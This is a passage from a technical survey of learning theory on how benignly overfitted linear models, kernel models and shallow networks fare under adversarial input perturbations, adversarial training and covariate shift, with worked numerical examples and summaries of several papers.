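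Let e = x·ŵ − x·w be the prediction error at a test input x. The worst move runs along ŵ and changes the prediction by α‖ŵ‖, up or down. The adversary picks the direction that makes the existing error worse, so the worst squared error is

(|e| + α‖ŵ‖)² = e² + 2α‖ŵ‖|e| + α²‖ŵ‖²

The middle term is never negative, so dropping it gives a lower bound. It is also at most the sum of the other two, because 2ab ≤ a² + b². Averaging over test inputs turns e² into the excess risk, so adversarial risk lies between R(ŵ) + α²‖ŵ‖² and twice that amount. Hao and Zhang use these bounds.

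If the inputs are Gaussian, the average of |e| is √(2R/π), and the adversarial risk is exactly R + α²‖ŵ‖² + 2α‖ŵ‖√(2R/π). The figures for the spike example below use this formula.

### How label noise lengthens the weights

In the spike example, the minimum-norm interpolator has an excess risk of about 0.03. Its weights have a squared length of about 10.9, of which about 10 comes from fitting the noise and 0.9 from the true signal. With a budget of 0.5, the noise part adds 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to the adversarial risk. The signal part and the middle term add about 0.2 and 0.4, for a total of about 3.2. This is worse than the adversarial risk at the same budget of both the true weights (0.25) and a predictor that always outputs zero (1.00).

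A budget of 0.5 is about 5 per cent of the length of a typical input. A random move of that length changes the prediction by about 0.005, but the worst move changes it by about 1.6. The worst move has a much larger effect because the interpolator fits the noise εᵢ in each training label by adding about εᵢ/100 times that example's tail part to its weights. A move of 0.5 towards one training example changes the prediction by only about 0.05εᵢ. But the tail parts are nearly at right angles to each other, so the adversary can move slightly towards every example with positive noise and slightly away from every example with negative noise. With 1,000 examples, the best combination of these moves has about √1,000, or 32, times the effect of moving the same distance towards a single example.

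The altered inputs are unusual, however, because the adversary moves them about 16 standard deviations along the tail part of the weight vector, where ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of about 0.03. Each tail coordinate changes by only about 5 per cent of its standard deviation, but the changes all line up with the fitted noise. The tail coordinates of ordinary inputs almost never line up this way, which is why the excess risk stays low.

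The same calculation works in general. Write T for the sum of the tail variances. Fitting noise of variance σ² in n labels takes a squared weight length of about

n × σ²/T

If the signal variances are fixed, low excess risk requires T/n to be small, because the tail's penalty shrinks the signal weights by roughly that fraction. But if T/n is small compared with σ², the weight vector is long. In the spike example, reducing T/n from 0.1 to 0.01 would cut the shrinkage error from about 0.01 to 0.0001 but raise the squared length from 10 to 100.

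Hao and Zhang's first theorem makes this precise. It assumes the conditions for benign overfitting and a noise variance σ² that is large compared with T/n, meaning that σ² divided by T/n tends to infinity. For any budget α > 0, as n grows,

R(ŵ) → 0 and R_adv(ŵ)/α² → ∞

with both limits holding in probability. The noise variance may itself tend to zero, as long as it does so more slowly than T/n. The true weights keep a bounded length throughout, so the divergence doesn't come from a true function that is itself fragile.

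The theorem doesn't give a rate, and the growth can be slow. In one of Hao and Zhang's examples, the i-th variance is 1/i for i up to exp(n^(3/4)), and the noise variance is 1/log n. The noise part of the squared length is then of order n^(1/4)/log n, which is about 1.1 at n = 10,000 and 2.3 at n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants. In the growing version of the spike example, by contrast, the adversarial risk at a budget of 0.5 rises from about 3 at n = 1,000 to about 25 at n = 1,000,000.

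The effect disappears without label noise. Hao and Zhang note that the minimum-norm interpolator is then the projection of the true weight vector onto the space spanned by the training inputs. A projection can't lengthen a vector, so the fitted weight vector is at most as long as the true one. In the spike example without noise, the fitted vector's squared length is 0.91.

### Ridge penalties and the trade-off

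A ridge penalty shortens the weights but also shrinks the signal further. In the spike example, let s be the ridge parameter plus the tail sum, which is 100. To correct an error rᵢ at a training example, the penalized model adds rᵢ/s times that example's tail part to the weights, instead of rᵢ/100 times it. The noise part of the squared length is about nσ²T/s², or 100,000/s². The signal weights behave as they would under a ridge parameter of s, so the signal bias, the excess risk from shrinkage, is (s/(1,000 + s))².

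| s | Ridge parameter | Noise part of squared length | Signal bias | Excess risk | Adversarial risk, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 3.2 |
| 300 | 200 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.59 |

A ridge parameter of 200 removes nearly 90% of the noise part and doubles the excess risk. Increasing it to 900 adds little robustness, because the signal bias now accounts for much of the adversarial risk.

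Hao and Zhang's second theorem extends this trade-off to every ridge parameter. Let ŵ₀ be the minimum-norm interpolator and ŵ_ρ the ridge predictor with parameter ρ. Then for every ρ > 0, as n grows,

R(ŵ_ρ)/(‖w‖² R(ŵ₀)) + R_adv(ŵ_ρ)/α² → ∞

A ridge predictor can therefore keep its adversarial risk bounded only if its excess risk becomes arbitrarily many times larger than the interpolator's. In addition to the assumptions of the first theorem, this result requires that the variances and the true weights don't fall too quickly and that the noise doesn't hide the signal. Hao and Zhang measure the decay with a cross effective rank. For a cut after the first j directions, it is

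c_j = (Σ λᵢwᵢ²)(Σ λᵢ) / (‖w‖² λ_{j+1}²), with both sums over i > j

With k the number of signal directions and R_k the effective rank of the tail, the extra conditions are:

- c_j reaches n√(max(k/n, n/R_k)) at some cut j = m that comes before k.
- For any signal direction whose variance becomes arbitrarily many times the largest tail variance, a ridge penalty per example equal to that direction's variance causes arbitrarily many times more signal bias than one equal to the largest tail variance.
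- The quantities σ²(Σ λᵢ over i > m)/(nλ_m²) and Σ σ²/(nλᵢ) over i ≤ m both tend to zero.

In the growing version of the spike example, a ridge predictor's excess risk can tend to zero while its adversarial risk stays bounded. Hao and Zhang describe the result as showing that the two risks can't both be small, which is too strong if "small" means tending to zero for the excess risk and staying bounded for the adversarial risk. At n = 1,000,000, the interpolator has an excess risk of about 0.0002 and an adversarial risk of about 25. The ridge predictor with s = 100,000 has an excess risk of about 0.008, which is 40 times higher but still low, and an adversarial risk of about 0.57. If s grows as n^0.9, the ridge predictor's excess risk tends to zero and its adversarial risk falls to that of the true weights. Its excess risk falls more slowly than the interpolator's, as n^(−0.2) rather than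 n^(−2/3).

Methods other than ridge regression can avoid even this loss. Hao and Zhang note that if the variances or the true weights fall quickly, a model that uses only the first few directions can have both a good convergence rate and low adversarial risk. In the original spike example, ordinary least squares on the ten signal directions has an excess risk of about 0.01 and an adversarial risk of about 0.34, both lower than in any row of the table. Hao and Zhang object that practitioners usually don't know how many directions to keep. Their theorem also excludes problems in which the true weight vector has a very small norm, because a larger ridge penalty then does little damage to the signal.

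### Kernel models and very wide networks

A very wide neural network is nearly linear in its parameters if its weights θ hardly move from their random starting values θ₀ during training. Its output is then close to a first-order expansion:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The assumption that the weights stay close enough for this to hold is called lazy training. The expansion is linear in the weights, with the gradient entries as features, and the inner product of the gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel. Gradient descent on squared error converges to the interpolator whose weights are closest to θ₀, which makes it a minimum-norm interpolator in terms of the change in the weights.

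Hao and Zhang study a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They train both layers in the lazy regime. The input has more dimensions than there are training examples, and the number of hidden units must grow faster than the square of the input dimension. Under benign-overfitting conditions adapted to this kernel, the excess risk tends to zero. The adversarial risk is at least a constant times

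α²σ²nT/V²

where V is the total variance of the inputs. The conditions make this bound diverge.

The formula resembles the one for ridge regression because the kernel is nearly linear on such inputs. Hao and Zhang approximate the kernel matrix by that of a linear model, plus a constant on the diagonal and a term that is the same for every pair of examples. The diagonal constant works like a ridge parameter of about 0.68V. The nonlinearity regularizes the network, but not enough to keep the adversarial risk bounded.

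Hao and Zhang's assumptions are far from ordinary networks. Their example of a suitable input distribution has n² dimensions, so the hidden layer must grow faster than n⁴, which is already 10¹² for 1,000 examples. The target function must also lie within a fixed distance of the starting weights, up to an error that they count as noise. The lower bound on adversarial risk grows only as n^(1/5), so going from 1,000 to a million examples multiplies it by about four.

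The later paper *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies inputs of fixed dimension d. In this setting, the minimum-norm interpolator may fail even on average error, so high adversarial risk alone would be little evidence about benign overfitting. But the paper also considers a kernel for which overfitting is benign in fixed dimension, and proves that the interpolator's adversarial risk still diverges. It gives a lower bound on adversarial risk even for predictors that stop training before they interpolate, provided that the training time exceeds n^(1 + 6/d), so early stopping helps only if training ends by then.

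### Interpolation without label noise

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that a ridge penalty can lower the adversarial risk of a linear model even if every training label is correct. This is compatible with Hao and Zhang's finding that noiseless interpolation is robust, by which they mean that its adversarial risk stays bounded. An interpolator with bounded risk can still do worse than the best ridge predictor.

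Donhauser and colleagues also use different data. Their inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in all d directions, and d grows in proportion to the number of training examples n. There is no low-variance tail, so overfitting isn't benign. With noiseless labels, the interpolator recovers the part of the true weight vector that lies in the span of the training inputs, which accounts for n/d of its squared length. If the true weight vector has length 1, the excess risk is 1 − n/d, which is 0.5 when d = 2n and 0.875 when d = 8n.

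Their adversary may move inputs only at right angles to the true weight vector, so the correct output never changes and the true weights have an adversarial risk of zero. Split the error in the fitted weights into a part a along the true weight vector and a part b at right angles to it. For a budget α and noiseless labels, the adversarial risk is

a² + (1 + α²)b² + √(8α²b²(a² + b²)/π)

The adversary can exploit only b. A ridge penalty reduces b and increases a. At a ridge parameter of zero, the effects of these changes on average error cancel to first order, so a small penalty barely raises average error without an adversary but helps against one. With d/n = 2, the interpolator has a² = b² = 0.25. A moderate penalty raises a² to about 0.33 and lowers b² to about 0.19, which increases the excess risk from 0.50 to 0.52.

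Donhauser and colleagues also derive the limiting risk for every ridge parameter and noise level. At a budget of 0.4, their formulas give these adversarial risks:

| d/n | Noise variance | Interpolator | Best ridge predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.13 | 0.86 |

Without noise, the effect is real but small, about 3 per cent at d/n = 2 and 8 per cent at d/n = 8. At d/n = 8, the best ridge predictor is almost the same as always predicting zero, which has a risk of exactly 1. Adding noise of variance 0.2 at d/n = 2 increases the gap from 0.02 to 0.27. Noise is therefore the main source of harm in this setting too.

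The spike example without noise gives the opposite result. At a budget of 0.5, the interpolator's adversarial risk is about 0.31, and a ridge parameter of 200 raises it to about 0.36. The tail already shrinks the signal, so a further penalty does more harm than good. Ridge regression therefore has an advantage on noiseless data only for some input distributions.

Donhauser and colleagues found a similar effect in shallow neural networks trained to tell images of the digit 1 from images of the digit 3. Even after they removed most label noise from the data, the networks were more robust if training stopped early. They also proved a version for classifiers, but those classifiers were trained adversarially, which changes the solution that training finds.

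Peng and Yang point out that Donhauser et al. and Hao and Zhang each analyse specific interpolators on specific distributions, so neither result excludes a more robust interpolator for the same data. In a linear model, though, an unrestricted adversary's effect depends only on the prediction error and the length of the weight vector. The minimum-norm interpolator has the shortest weight vector of any linear interpolator, so Hao and Zhang's divergence result applies to all linear interpolators in their setting.

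### Two-layer networks that learn their own features

Nonlinear networks can fit the data in more ways, but training may not lead to a robust solution. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some of the solutions that fit the data, in ReLU networks with one hidden layer outside the lazy regime. The data have no label noise, so this isn't benign overfitting.

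The inputs form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has one true class, its centre has length √d, and different centres are nearly at right angles. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a standard classification loss. Earlier work showed that once such a network fits its training data, its weight vector converges in direction to a solution of the first-order conditions for minimising the length of that vector while giving every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. This solution is the counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolator for these networks, although it may not have the smallest norm.

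Frei and colleagues prove that every such solution has low test error if n is at least k(ln d)² and not extremely large relative to d. The lower bound is roughly the number of examples needed for every cluster to appear in the training set. They then compare two networks.

The first network is built by hand, with one hidden unit per cluster. Each unit is active near its own cluster and inactive near the others. A typical input has to move more than √d/8 to change its predicted class. This distance has the largest possible order of magnitude, because the clusters are only about √d apart.

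The second is any network that training can converge to. If both classes contain a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the predicted class of nearly every input. With many clusters, this size is much smaller than √d. The direction is the same for all inputs apart from its sign, and it works on every network that satisfies the first-order conditions.

A linear classifier shows why. Suppose d is 1,000,000 and there are 100 tight clusters with exactly perpendicular centres, each of length 1,000. The classifier's weight vector is the sum of the centres, each multiplied by +1 or −1 for its class and divided by d. At a cluster's centre, the score is 1 in favour of the correct class. Moving the input by 10 along one centre changes the score by only 0.01, but moving it by 10 along all 100 at once can lower the score by 1, to 0. The total length of that move is √100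 × 10 = 100. At the same point, the hand-built network responds to only one centre, and its score keeps the correct sign until the input has moved at least 500.

Frei and colleagues prove that trained ReLU networks, much like the linear classifier, stay sensitive to all k cluster directions. As in the spike example, the adversary adds up many small effects from nearly perpendicular directions, but here the effects come from correctly learned clusters instead of fitted noise. The perturbation needed is small relative to √d but can still grow with d. With about √d clusters, it is of order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Hao and Zhang's interpolator, by contrast, has unbounded adversarial risk at any fixed perturbation budget.

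The result holds for any number of hidden units, so making the network wider doesn't solve the problem. However, a predictor can fit the data exactly without having this problem. Frei and colleagues note that for tight clusters, the nearest-neighbour rule also interpolates and classifies new inputs correctly, but changing its prediction requires moving the input a distance of order √d.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) had already proved a similar weakness at the training points when these are nearly orthogonal to one another, which requires fewer examples than dimensions. Frei and colleagues need only the cluster centres to be nearly orthogonal, so their result covers test inputs and much larger samples. But it still assumes few enough clusters that a linear classifier could separate the classes, and they leave harder distributions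 and deeper networks open.

The adversarial weakness that Frei and colleagues found depends on the architecture as well as on the training method and the data. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replace the ReLU with a polynomial version and prove that gradient flow on clustered data then finds a network that generalizes well and resists adversarial perturbations.

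## Theory of adversarial training in overparameterized linear models

Adversarial training moves each training input to the point within a perturbation budget where the model's loss is highest, then fits the model to the altered inputs. A linear classifier trained this way can fit noisy labels exactly and still resist attack if the classes are far apart compared with the budget. In linear regression, a model trained with a fixed budget no longer fits the training labels exactly once the sample is large enough, under the conditions in which Hao and Zhang found unbounded adversarial risk.

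### The penalty inside the adversarial objective

In linear regression with budget α, adversarial training chooses the weights v that minimize

(1/n) Σ max (yᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ)·v)², with the maximum over all moves δᵢ of length at most α

The move affects the error only through δᵢ·v, which can take any value between −α‖v‖_* and α‖v‖_*. Here ‖v‖_* is the dual norm of v, the largest value of u·v over all moves u of length 1. As with a test input, the worst move adds to the existing error, so the objective equals

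(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − xᵢ·v| + α‖v‖_*)²

The dual norm depends on which norm limits the adversary's perturbation. If the limit is on Euclidean length, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of v. If the adversary may change every coordinate by up to α, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in v. With v = (3, 4) and α = 0.1, the adversary adds 0.5 to each error under the Euclidean limit and 0.7 under the per-coordinate limit.

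Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the same kind of formula for general convex losses. In classification with labels ±1, the adversary lowers every training score yᵢxᵢ·v by α‖v‖_*, and the loss is evaluated at the lowered score.

Expanding the square in the regression objective gives three terms:

(mean squared error) + 2α‖v‖_* × (mean absolute error) + α²‖v‖_*²

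For Euclidean budgets, the last term is a ridge penalty. The middle term has a kink wherever a training error is zero, which can keep errors at exactly zero. Adversarial training can therefore interpolate with a positive budget, whereas ridge regression interpolates only in the limit of a zero penalty.

### The threshold for interpolation in regression

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, with more weights than examples, the minimum-norm interpolator solves the adversarial training problem if and only if the budget is at or below a threshold. (The norm it minimizes is the dual norm.) For Euclidean budgets, write the interpolator as ŵ = Σ cᵢxᵢ. Their threshold is then

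‖ŵ‖ / (n × the largest |cᵢ|)

The formula comes from comparing how a small error changes two terms. Leaving an error t at example i raises the middle term by 2α‖ŵ‖t/n and lowers the last term by up to 2α²|cᵢ|t. The decrease can exceed the increase once α is above ‖ŵ‖/(n|cᵢ|), so as α grows, the model first stops fitting the example with the largest |cᵢ|.

With a single training example, the switch is abrupt. If the input has length 1 and the label is 1, the best weights have the form ax, and the objective is (|1 − a| + α|a|)². The minimum is at a = 1, a perfect fit, when the budget α is below 1, and at a = 0 when α is above 1. With more data there is an intermediate range of budgets. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the solutions in this range resemble ridge regression for Euclidean budgets and the Lasso, which penalizes the sum of absolute weights, for coordinatewise budgets. The all-zero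 solution is optimal once α reaches ‖Xᵀy‖/Σ|yᵢ|.

In the spike example, cᵢ is about εᵢ/100, and the largest of 1,000 noise values is about 3.4. With ‖ŵ‖ at about 3.3, the threshold is about 0.1. The all-zero solution takes over at a budget of about 1. Treating each example's tail part as separately adjustable, as before, gives these estimates:

| Training budget | Mean squared training error | Excess risk | Adversarial risk, test budget 0.5 |
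|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 1 or more | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training with a budget of 0.5 removes most of the adversarial risk, but the model no longer fits the noise. Its result is close to the best ridge predictor's in the earlier table (0.59). Training with a budget below 0.1 changes nothing.

This conflict between robustness and interpolation grows with the sample size. An interpolator has no training error, so its adversarial objective is α² times its squared length, which is at least α²‖ŵ‖². The true weights have an objective of at most about 2σ² + 2α²‖w‖². Under Hao and Zhang's conditions, ‖ŵ‖ grows without limit while this bound on the true weights' objective stays bounded. For any fixed budget, the true weights therefore eventually have a lower objective than every interpolator, and adversarial training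 cannot return an interpolator. In the growing version of the spike example, the threshold has fallen to about 0.02 at n = 1,000,000. With a budget of 0.5 at that sample size, the objective is about 25 for the best interpolator and about 2 for the true weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues read the threshold more favourably. In their experiments it rises as they add features to a fixed number of examples, and they argue that an interpolator with a higher threshold should be more robust. Their supporting bound is

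√(adversarial risk) − √(standard risk) ≤ (test budget/threshold) × √(adversarial training error at the threshold)

where both risks also count the noise in fresh labels. But an interpolator's adversarial training error at the threshold is the squared product of the threshold and ‖ŵ‖_*. The threshold cancels, which leaves the test budget times ‖ŵ‖_*. The bound thus guarantees robustness only where the weights are short. Adding features can shorten them, as in those experiments, while benign overfitting of noisy labels can lengthen them. The norms also have to match. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm can become more vulnerable to coordinatewise attacks as features are added, and their bound for that case grows with the square root of the number of features.

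*Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) also finds a link to ridge regression, by analyzing stochastic gradient descent that draws a fresh example at every step. For least squares with Gaussian inputs from one class, if the ratio of the weights' length to their root mean squared error converges, the weights converge to the solution of a ridge problem whose ridge parameter is set by the training process. Because no example recurs, the model has no fixed set of noisy labels to memorize, so the result describes the regularizing effect of adversarial training but does not cover interpolation.

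### Noisy labels in well-separated classes

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit flipped labels and still have near-optimal adversarial risk. In their model the two classes are equally likely, and an input from class y = ±1 is yμ + ξ. The vector μ sets the separation of the classes, and ξ has d independent coordinates with light (sub-Gaussian) tails. Up to a share η of labels are wrong. Training is gradient descent on an exponential loss, whose adversarial form is

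Σ exp(−yᵢxᵢ·v + α‖v‖_*)

For Euclidean budgets and long training, the adversarial risk is with high probability at most

η + exp(−C₁ [(‖μ‖² − 4α‖μ‖)/((C₂ + α)√d) − α]²)

where C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants. Chen and colleagues count errors against the noisy test labels, so η is about the best that a classifier can achieve. The theorem requires that

- d is at least a large constant times both n‖μ‖² and n² log n
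- η is below a small constant
- α is bounded by a constant and no larger than the margin by which a linear classifier can separate the training data
- ‖μ‖² is at least a large constant times both log n and α‖μ‖

With n fixed and d growing, the bound approaches η if ‖μ‖ grows as d^r with 1/4 < r ≤ 1/2. In the usual limit for benign overfitting, the sample grows instead. For perturbations measured in an ℓ_p norm with p > 2, the perturbation budget must also shrink, to order ‖μ‖/d^(1−1/p). As p increases, this approaches ‖μ‖/d, which allows only a very small change to each coordinate.

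#### How the classifier absorbs flipped labels

Suppose d = 1,000,000, ‖μ‖ = 50, n = 100, the noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1, and ten training labels are wrong. After one step from zero, gradient descent has weights proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This classifier already fits all 100 labels. A mislabeled example adds its own squared length, about 1,000,000, to its score, while the class signal from the other examples subtracts only about 200,000. Each mislabeled example therefore lies about 74 from the decision boundary, on the side of its wrong label.

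The centre of each class is 18.6 from the boundary on the correct side, and the distances of fresh inputs vary around that value with a standard deviation of 1. An adversary that can move an input by at most 5 therefore almost never succeeds. The examples with flipped labels don't help the adversary, because a typical test input is about 1,400 away from them. The covering arguments of Sanyal and colleagues and of Paleka and Sanyal require far denser data.

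Label noise still reduces robustness in this example. Training on correct labels would put the class centres 22.4 from the boundary, and the best linear classifier would put them 50 away. At a budget of 20, the adversarial error against true labels is about 1 per cent after training on correct labels and about 92 per cent after training on noisy ones. Both classifiers have zero adversarial error on their training sets at that budget. The description "near-optimal" therefore applies to small budgets, and a classifier that is robust at a budget of 5 may fail at a larger budget where a better one would not.

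#### The assumption that separates classification from regression

Chen and colleagues let the class separation grow with d while the budget α stays bounded. In Hao and Zhang's regression problems, the true weights have bounded length, and nothing comparable grows to offset the noise in the fitted weights. Regression also differs in that fitting noise requires weights of some minimum length, whereas rescaling a classifier's weights changes none of its decisions. A classifier's robustness depends on how the distance from class centre to boundary, μ·v/‖v‖, compares with α. Fitting flipped labels shortens this distance, but in the theorem's regime it still grows beyond any fixed budget.

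For Euclidean budgets, ordinary and adversarial training converge in direction to the same maximum-margin classifier, so adversarial training isn't the source of the robustness. For weights of a given length, the adversary lowers every margin by the same amount, so the classifier with the largest ordinary margin also has the largest adversarial margin. The theorem is therefore equally a result about ordinary interpolating classifiers on well-separated data. Under other norms, the two kinds of training can lead to different classifiers.

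Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 50 training examples, 10 per cent label noise and several growth rates for ‖μ‖. Training error reaches zero in every case. When ‖μ‖ is d^0.3 or d^0.4, both standard and adversarial risk fall steadily to 0.1 as d increases. At d^0.2, both risks fall at first and then rise, as the theory suggests. The simulations use a Euclidean budget of only 0.1, so they test the role of separation more thoroughly than the limits of robustness. The setting is also more favourable than that of deep networks on real images, where experimenters have found that overfitting during adversarial training reduces robustness.

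*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of result to a simplified transformer, which uses attention weights to combine image patches. One patch carries one of two perpendicular class signals of length ‖μ‖, and the other patches contain noise. If the sample size and signal-to-noise ratio are large enough, adversarial training reaches near-zero robust training loss and low robust test error. When the maximum perturbation size is below about ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention dimension, attention learns almost as it does in ordinary training. For larger perturbations, up to a constant fraction of ‖μ‖, attention stays uniform and the network behaves like a linear model.

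The data in this theorem contain no wrong labels, so "overfitting" here means a near-perfect fit to noisy inputs, not memorization of label noise. Zhang and colleagues also prove that every classifier has robust error of at least 0.25 once the budget per patch reaches ‖μ‖. Their set-up implies a stronger limit. The two signals are about 1.41‖μ‖ apart, so an adversary with a budget of 0.71‖μ‖ can move both to their midpoint, where any classifier must be wrong about one of them and the error is at least one half.

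### Trade-offs and the number of parameters

Adversarial training in regression usually raises standard risk, even with unlimited data. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) calculate the standard and adversarial risks exactly for Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all directions. They find that shrinking the true weights gives the best achievable trade-offs between the two risks. Suppose the true weights have length 1, the noise variance is 1 and the perturbation budget at test time is 0.5. The true weights then have a standard risk of 1.00 and an adversarial risk of 2.05, slightly worse than the all-zero predictor's 2.00. Shrinking them to 52 per cent of their length lowers the adversarial risk to 1.76 but raises the standard risk to 1.23.

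This trade-off depends on how error is measured. Javanmard and colleagues compare predictions with noisy test labels, so the adversary can add to the error already caused by noise. If predictions are instead compared with the true function, as in the spike example, the true weights minimize both risks at this budget and the trade-off disappears.

With finite data, the effect of adversarial training on standard risk depends on the ratio of examples to parameters. When there are fewer examples than parameters, small and moderate training budgets reduce standard risk because the implied penalty shrinks noisy weights. With ten examples per parameter, there is little noise to remove, and larger budgets soon raise standard risk. Ordinary least squares has a peak in standard risk where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. Javanmard and colleagues also find that this peak moves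 to larger models as the training budget increases.

In that model, adding parameters also adds input dimensions. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) separates the two with a random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the second is trained. The true function is linear, with a coefficient vector of length 1. Without an adversary, standard risk is lowest with infinitely many features. With three examples per input dimension, no label noise and perturbation budgets up to 0.5, adversarial risk is lowest when the number of features is finite and somewhat above the number of examples, and it rises as more features are added. In some cases with far more examples per dimension, adversarial risk rises over the whole range of feature counts, even at a budget of 0.1.

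At budgets of 1 or more, the trained model has a higher adversarial risk than the all-zero predictor at every model size, partly because the adversary is so strong. Without label noise, even the true function has an adversarial risk of 1 at a budget of 1, the same as predicting zero. The results at small budgets are better evidence that extra parameters do harm.

Peng and Yang point out that these adversarially trained models don't interpolate. For the linear model, this follows from the threshold of Ribeiro and colleagues. With a fixed ratio of parameters to examples, the largest coefficient |cᵢ| grows relative to a typical one as n increases, so the threshold shrinks roughly as 1/√(log n) and eventually falls below any fixed budget. The harm that Hassani and Javanmard found therefore comes from adding parameters to a model that no longer fits its labels exactly. This is compatible with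 the law of robustness, under which only models that interpolate smoothly need many parameters. Hassani and Javanmard suggest that a smaller model with some training error may be more robust than a large one that fits everything.

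## Theory of interpolation under covariate shift

A benignly overfitted linear model can lose its accuracy when the test inputs vary more in the tail directions than the training inputs, because the model's weights in those directions fit the label noise. Extra variance in the signal directions usually reduces accuracy much less. Some theorists have proved that adding parameters makes a model more robust to shift. These findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the tail of the target distribution.

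### Model shift, bias and variance

Let w_S and w_T be the true weights on the source and target distributions, and let w̄ be the fitted weight vector averaged over the noise in the training labels. The error in the fitted weights is then

ŵ − w_T = (ŵ − w̄) + (w̄ − w_S) + (w_S − w_T)

The first difference comes from label noise, and its contribution to the target risk is the variance. The second is the bias, which in the spike example is mostly the shrinkage of the signal weights. The third is model shift, a change in the relation of label to input. The noise averages to zero, so the first difference has no cross terms with the others:

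R_target = Σ τᵢ × (variance of ŵᵢ) + Σ τᵢ × (biasᵢ + model shiftᵢ)²

If one true signal weight changes by 0.3 and the target inputs have variance τᵢ = 1 in its direction i, the target risk rises by about 0.09. More source data can't remove this error, whether or not the model interpolates. Under pure covariate shift the true weights stay the same, so only the variance and the bias remain.

Mallinar, Zane, Frei and Yu bound both for the minimum-norm interpolator in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024). With λᵢ for the source variances and k signal directions, their variance bound is, up to constant factors,

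σ² [ (1/n) Σ (τᵢ/λᵢ) over i ≤ k + n Σ (τᵢ/λᵢ)λᵢ² over i > k, divided by (Σ λᵢ over i > k)² ]

Each direction contributes what it does on the source distribution, multiplied by the ratio of target to source variance in that direction. If every ratio is 1, the bound reduces to the earlier σ²(k/n + n/R_k).

In the spike example, the two noise terms are each about 0.01, and these estimates show how they change:

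| Target distribution | Noise, signal directions | Noise, tail directions | Total noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Signal variances doubled | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Tail variances multiplied by 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance 1 in every direction | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |

Doubling the signal variances also doubles the shrinkage error, from about 0.01 to 0.02. In the third row, the interpolator does no better than a predictor that always outputs zero, which has an excess risk of 1. The shift in that row is large, since typical target inputs are about ten times as long as source inputs.

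If every ratio τᵢ/λᵢ is at most a constant C, the weighting identity implies that the target risk is at most C times the source risk. A fixed hundredfold increase in the tail variances therefore becomes harmless as the sample grows. In the growing version of the spike example, the noise term under this shift falls from 1.0 at n = 1,000 to about 0.01 at n = 1,000,000. In the last row of the table, by contrast, the source's tail variances shrink as 1/n while the target's stay at 1, so the ratio grows with n and the noise term rises from 10 to about 100.

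When the target distribution has variance 1 in every direction, the target risk is the squared length of ŵ − w, so it diverges under Hao and Zhang's conditions for unbounded adversarial risk.

### Beneficial and malignant shifts

Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if the target risk is lower than the source risk, and malignant if it is higher. A shift that lowers all the variances is beneficial, and one that raises them all is malignant. If the signal and tail variances move in opposite directions, whether the shift is beneficial or malignant depends on how overparameterized the model is.

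Suppose that the tail of the spike example keeps its total variance of 100 but has a different number of directions. The noise terms are then:

| Tail directions | No shift | Signal halved, tail doubled | Signal doubled, tail halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.060 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.021 |

With 20,000 tail directions, most of the noise error comes from the tail, so a shift helps if it lowers the tail variance. With a million, the tail contributes little, so whether a shift helps depends mainly on the signal variances. The signal and tail terms are equal when the effective rank R_k is n²/k, which is 100,000 in the spike example. Both mixed shifts slightly increase the noise term in that example.

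The bounds hold only up to constants, so they can't classify a shift that changes the risk by a small factor, as in the middle row. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, point out that Mallinar and colleagues assume independent coordinates and the same uncorrelated directions for source and target. Mallinar and colleagues' bias bound is also looser than Tsigler and Bartlett's, even without a shift. They saw both kinds of shift in tests on image data and neural networks.

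### Target distributions that keep ridge regression benign

Real shifts can also create correlations between directions that were uncorrelated in training. Tang and colleagues allow any target covariance, and require of the source only that a few directions dominate and that the tail has high effective rank. Their variance bound has the same form as the one above, with τᵢ now the target variance along the source's i-th direction. For ridge regression, including the limit of a zero ridge parameter, their bias bound is a constant times

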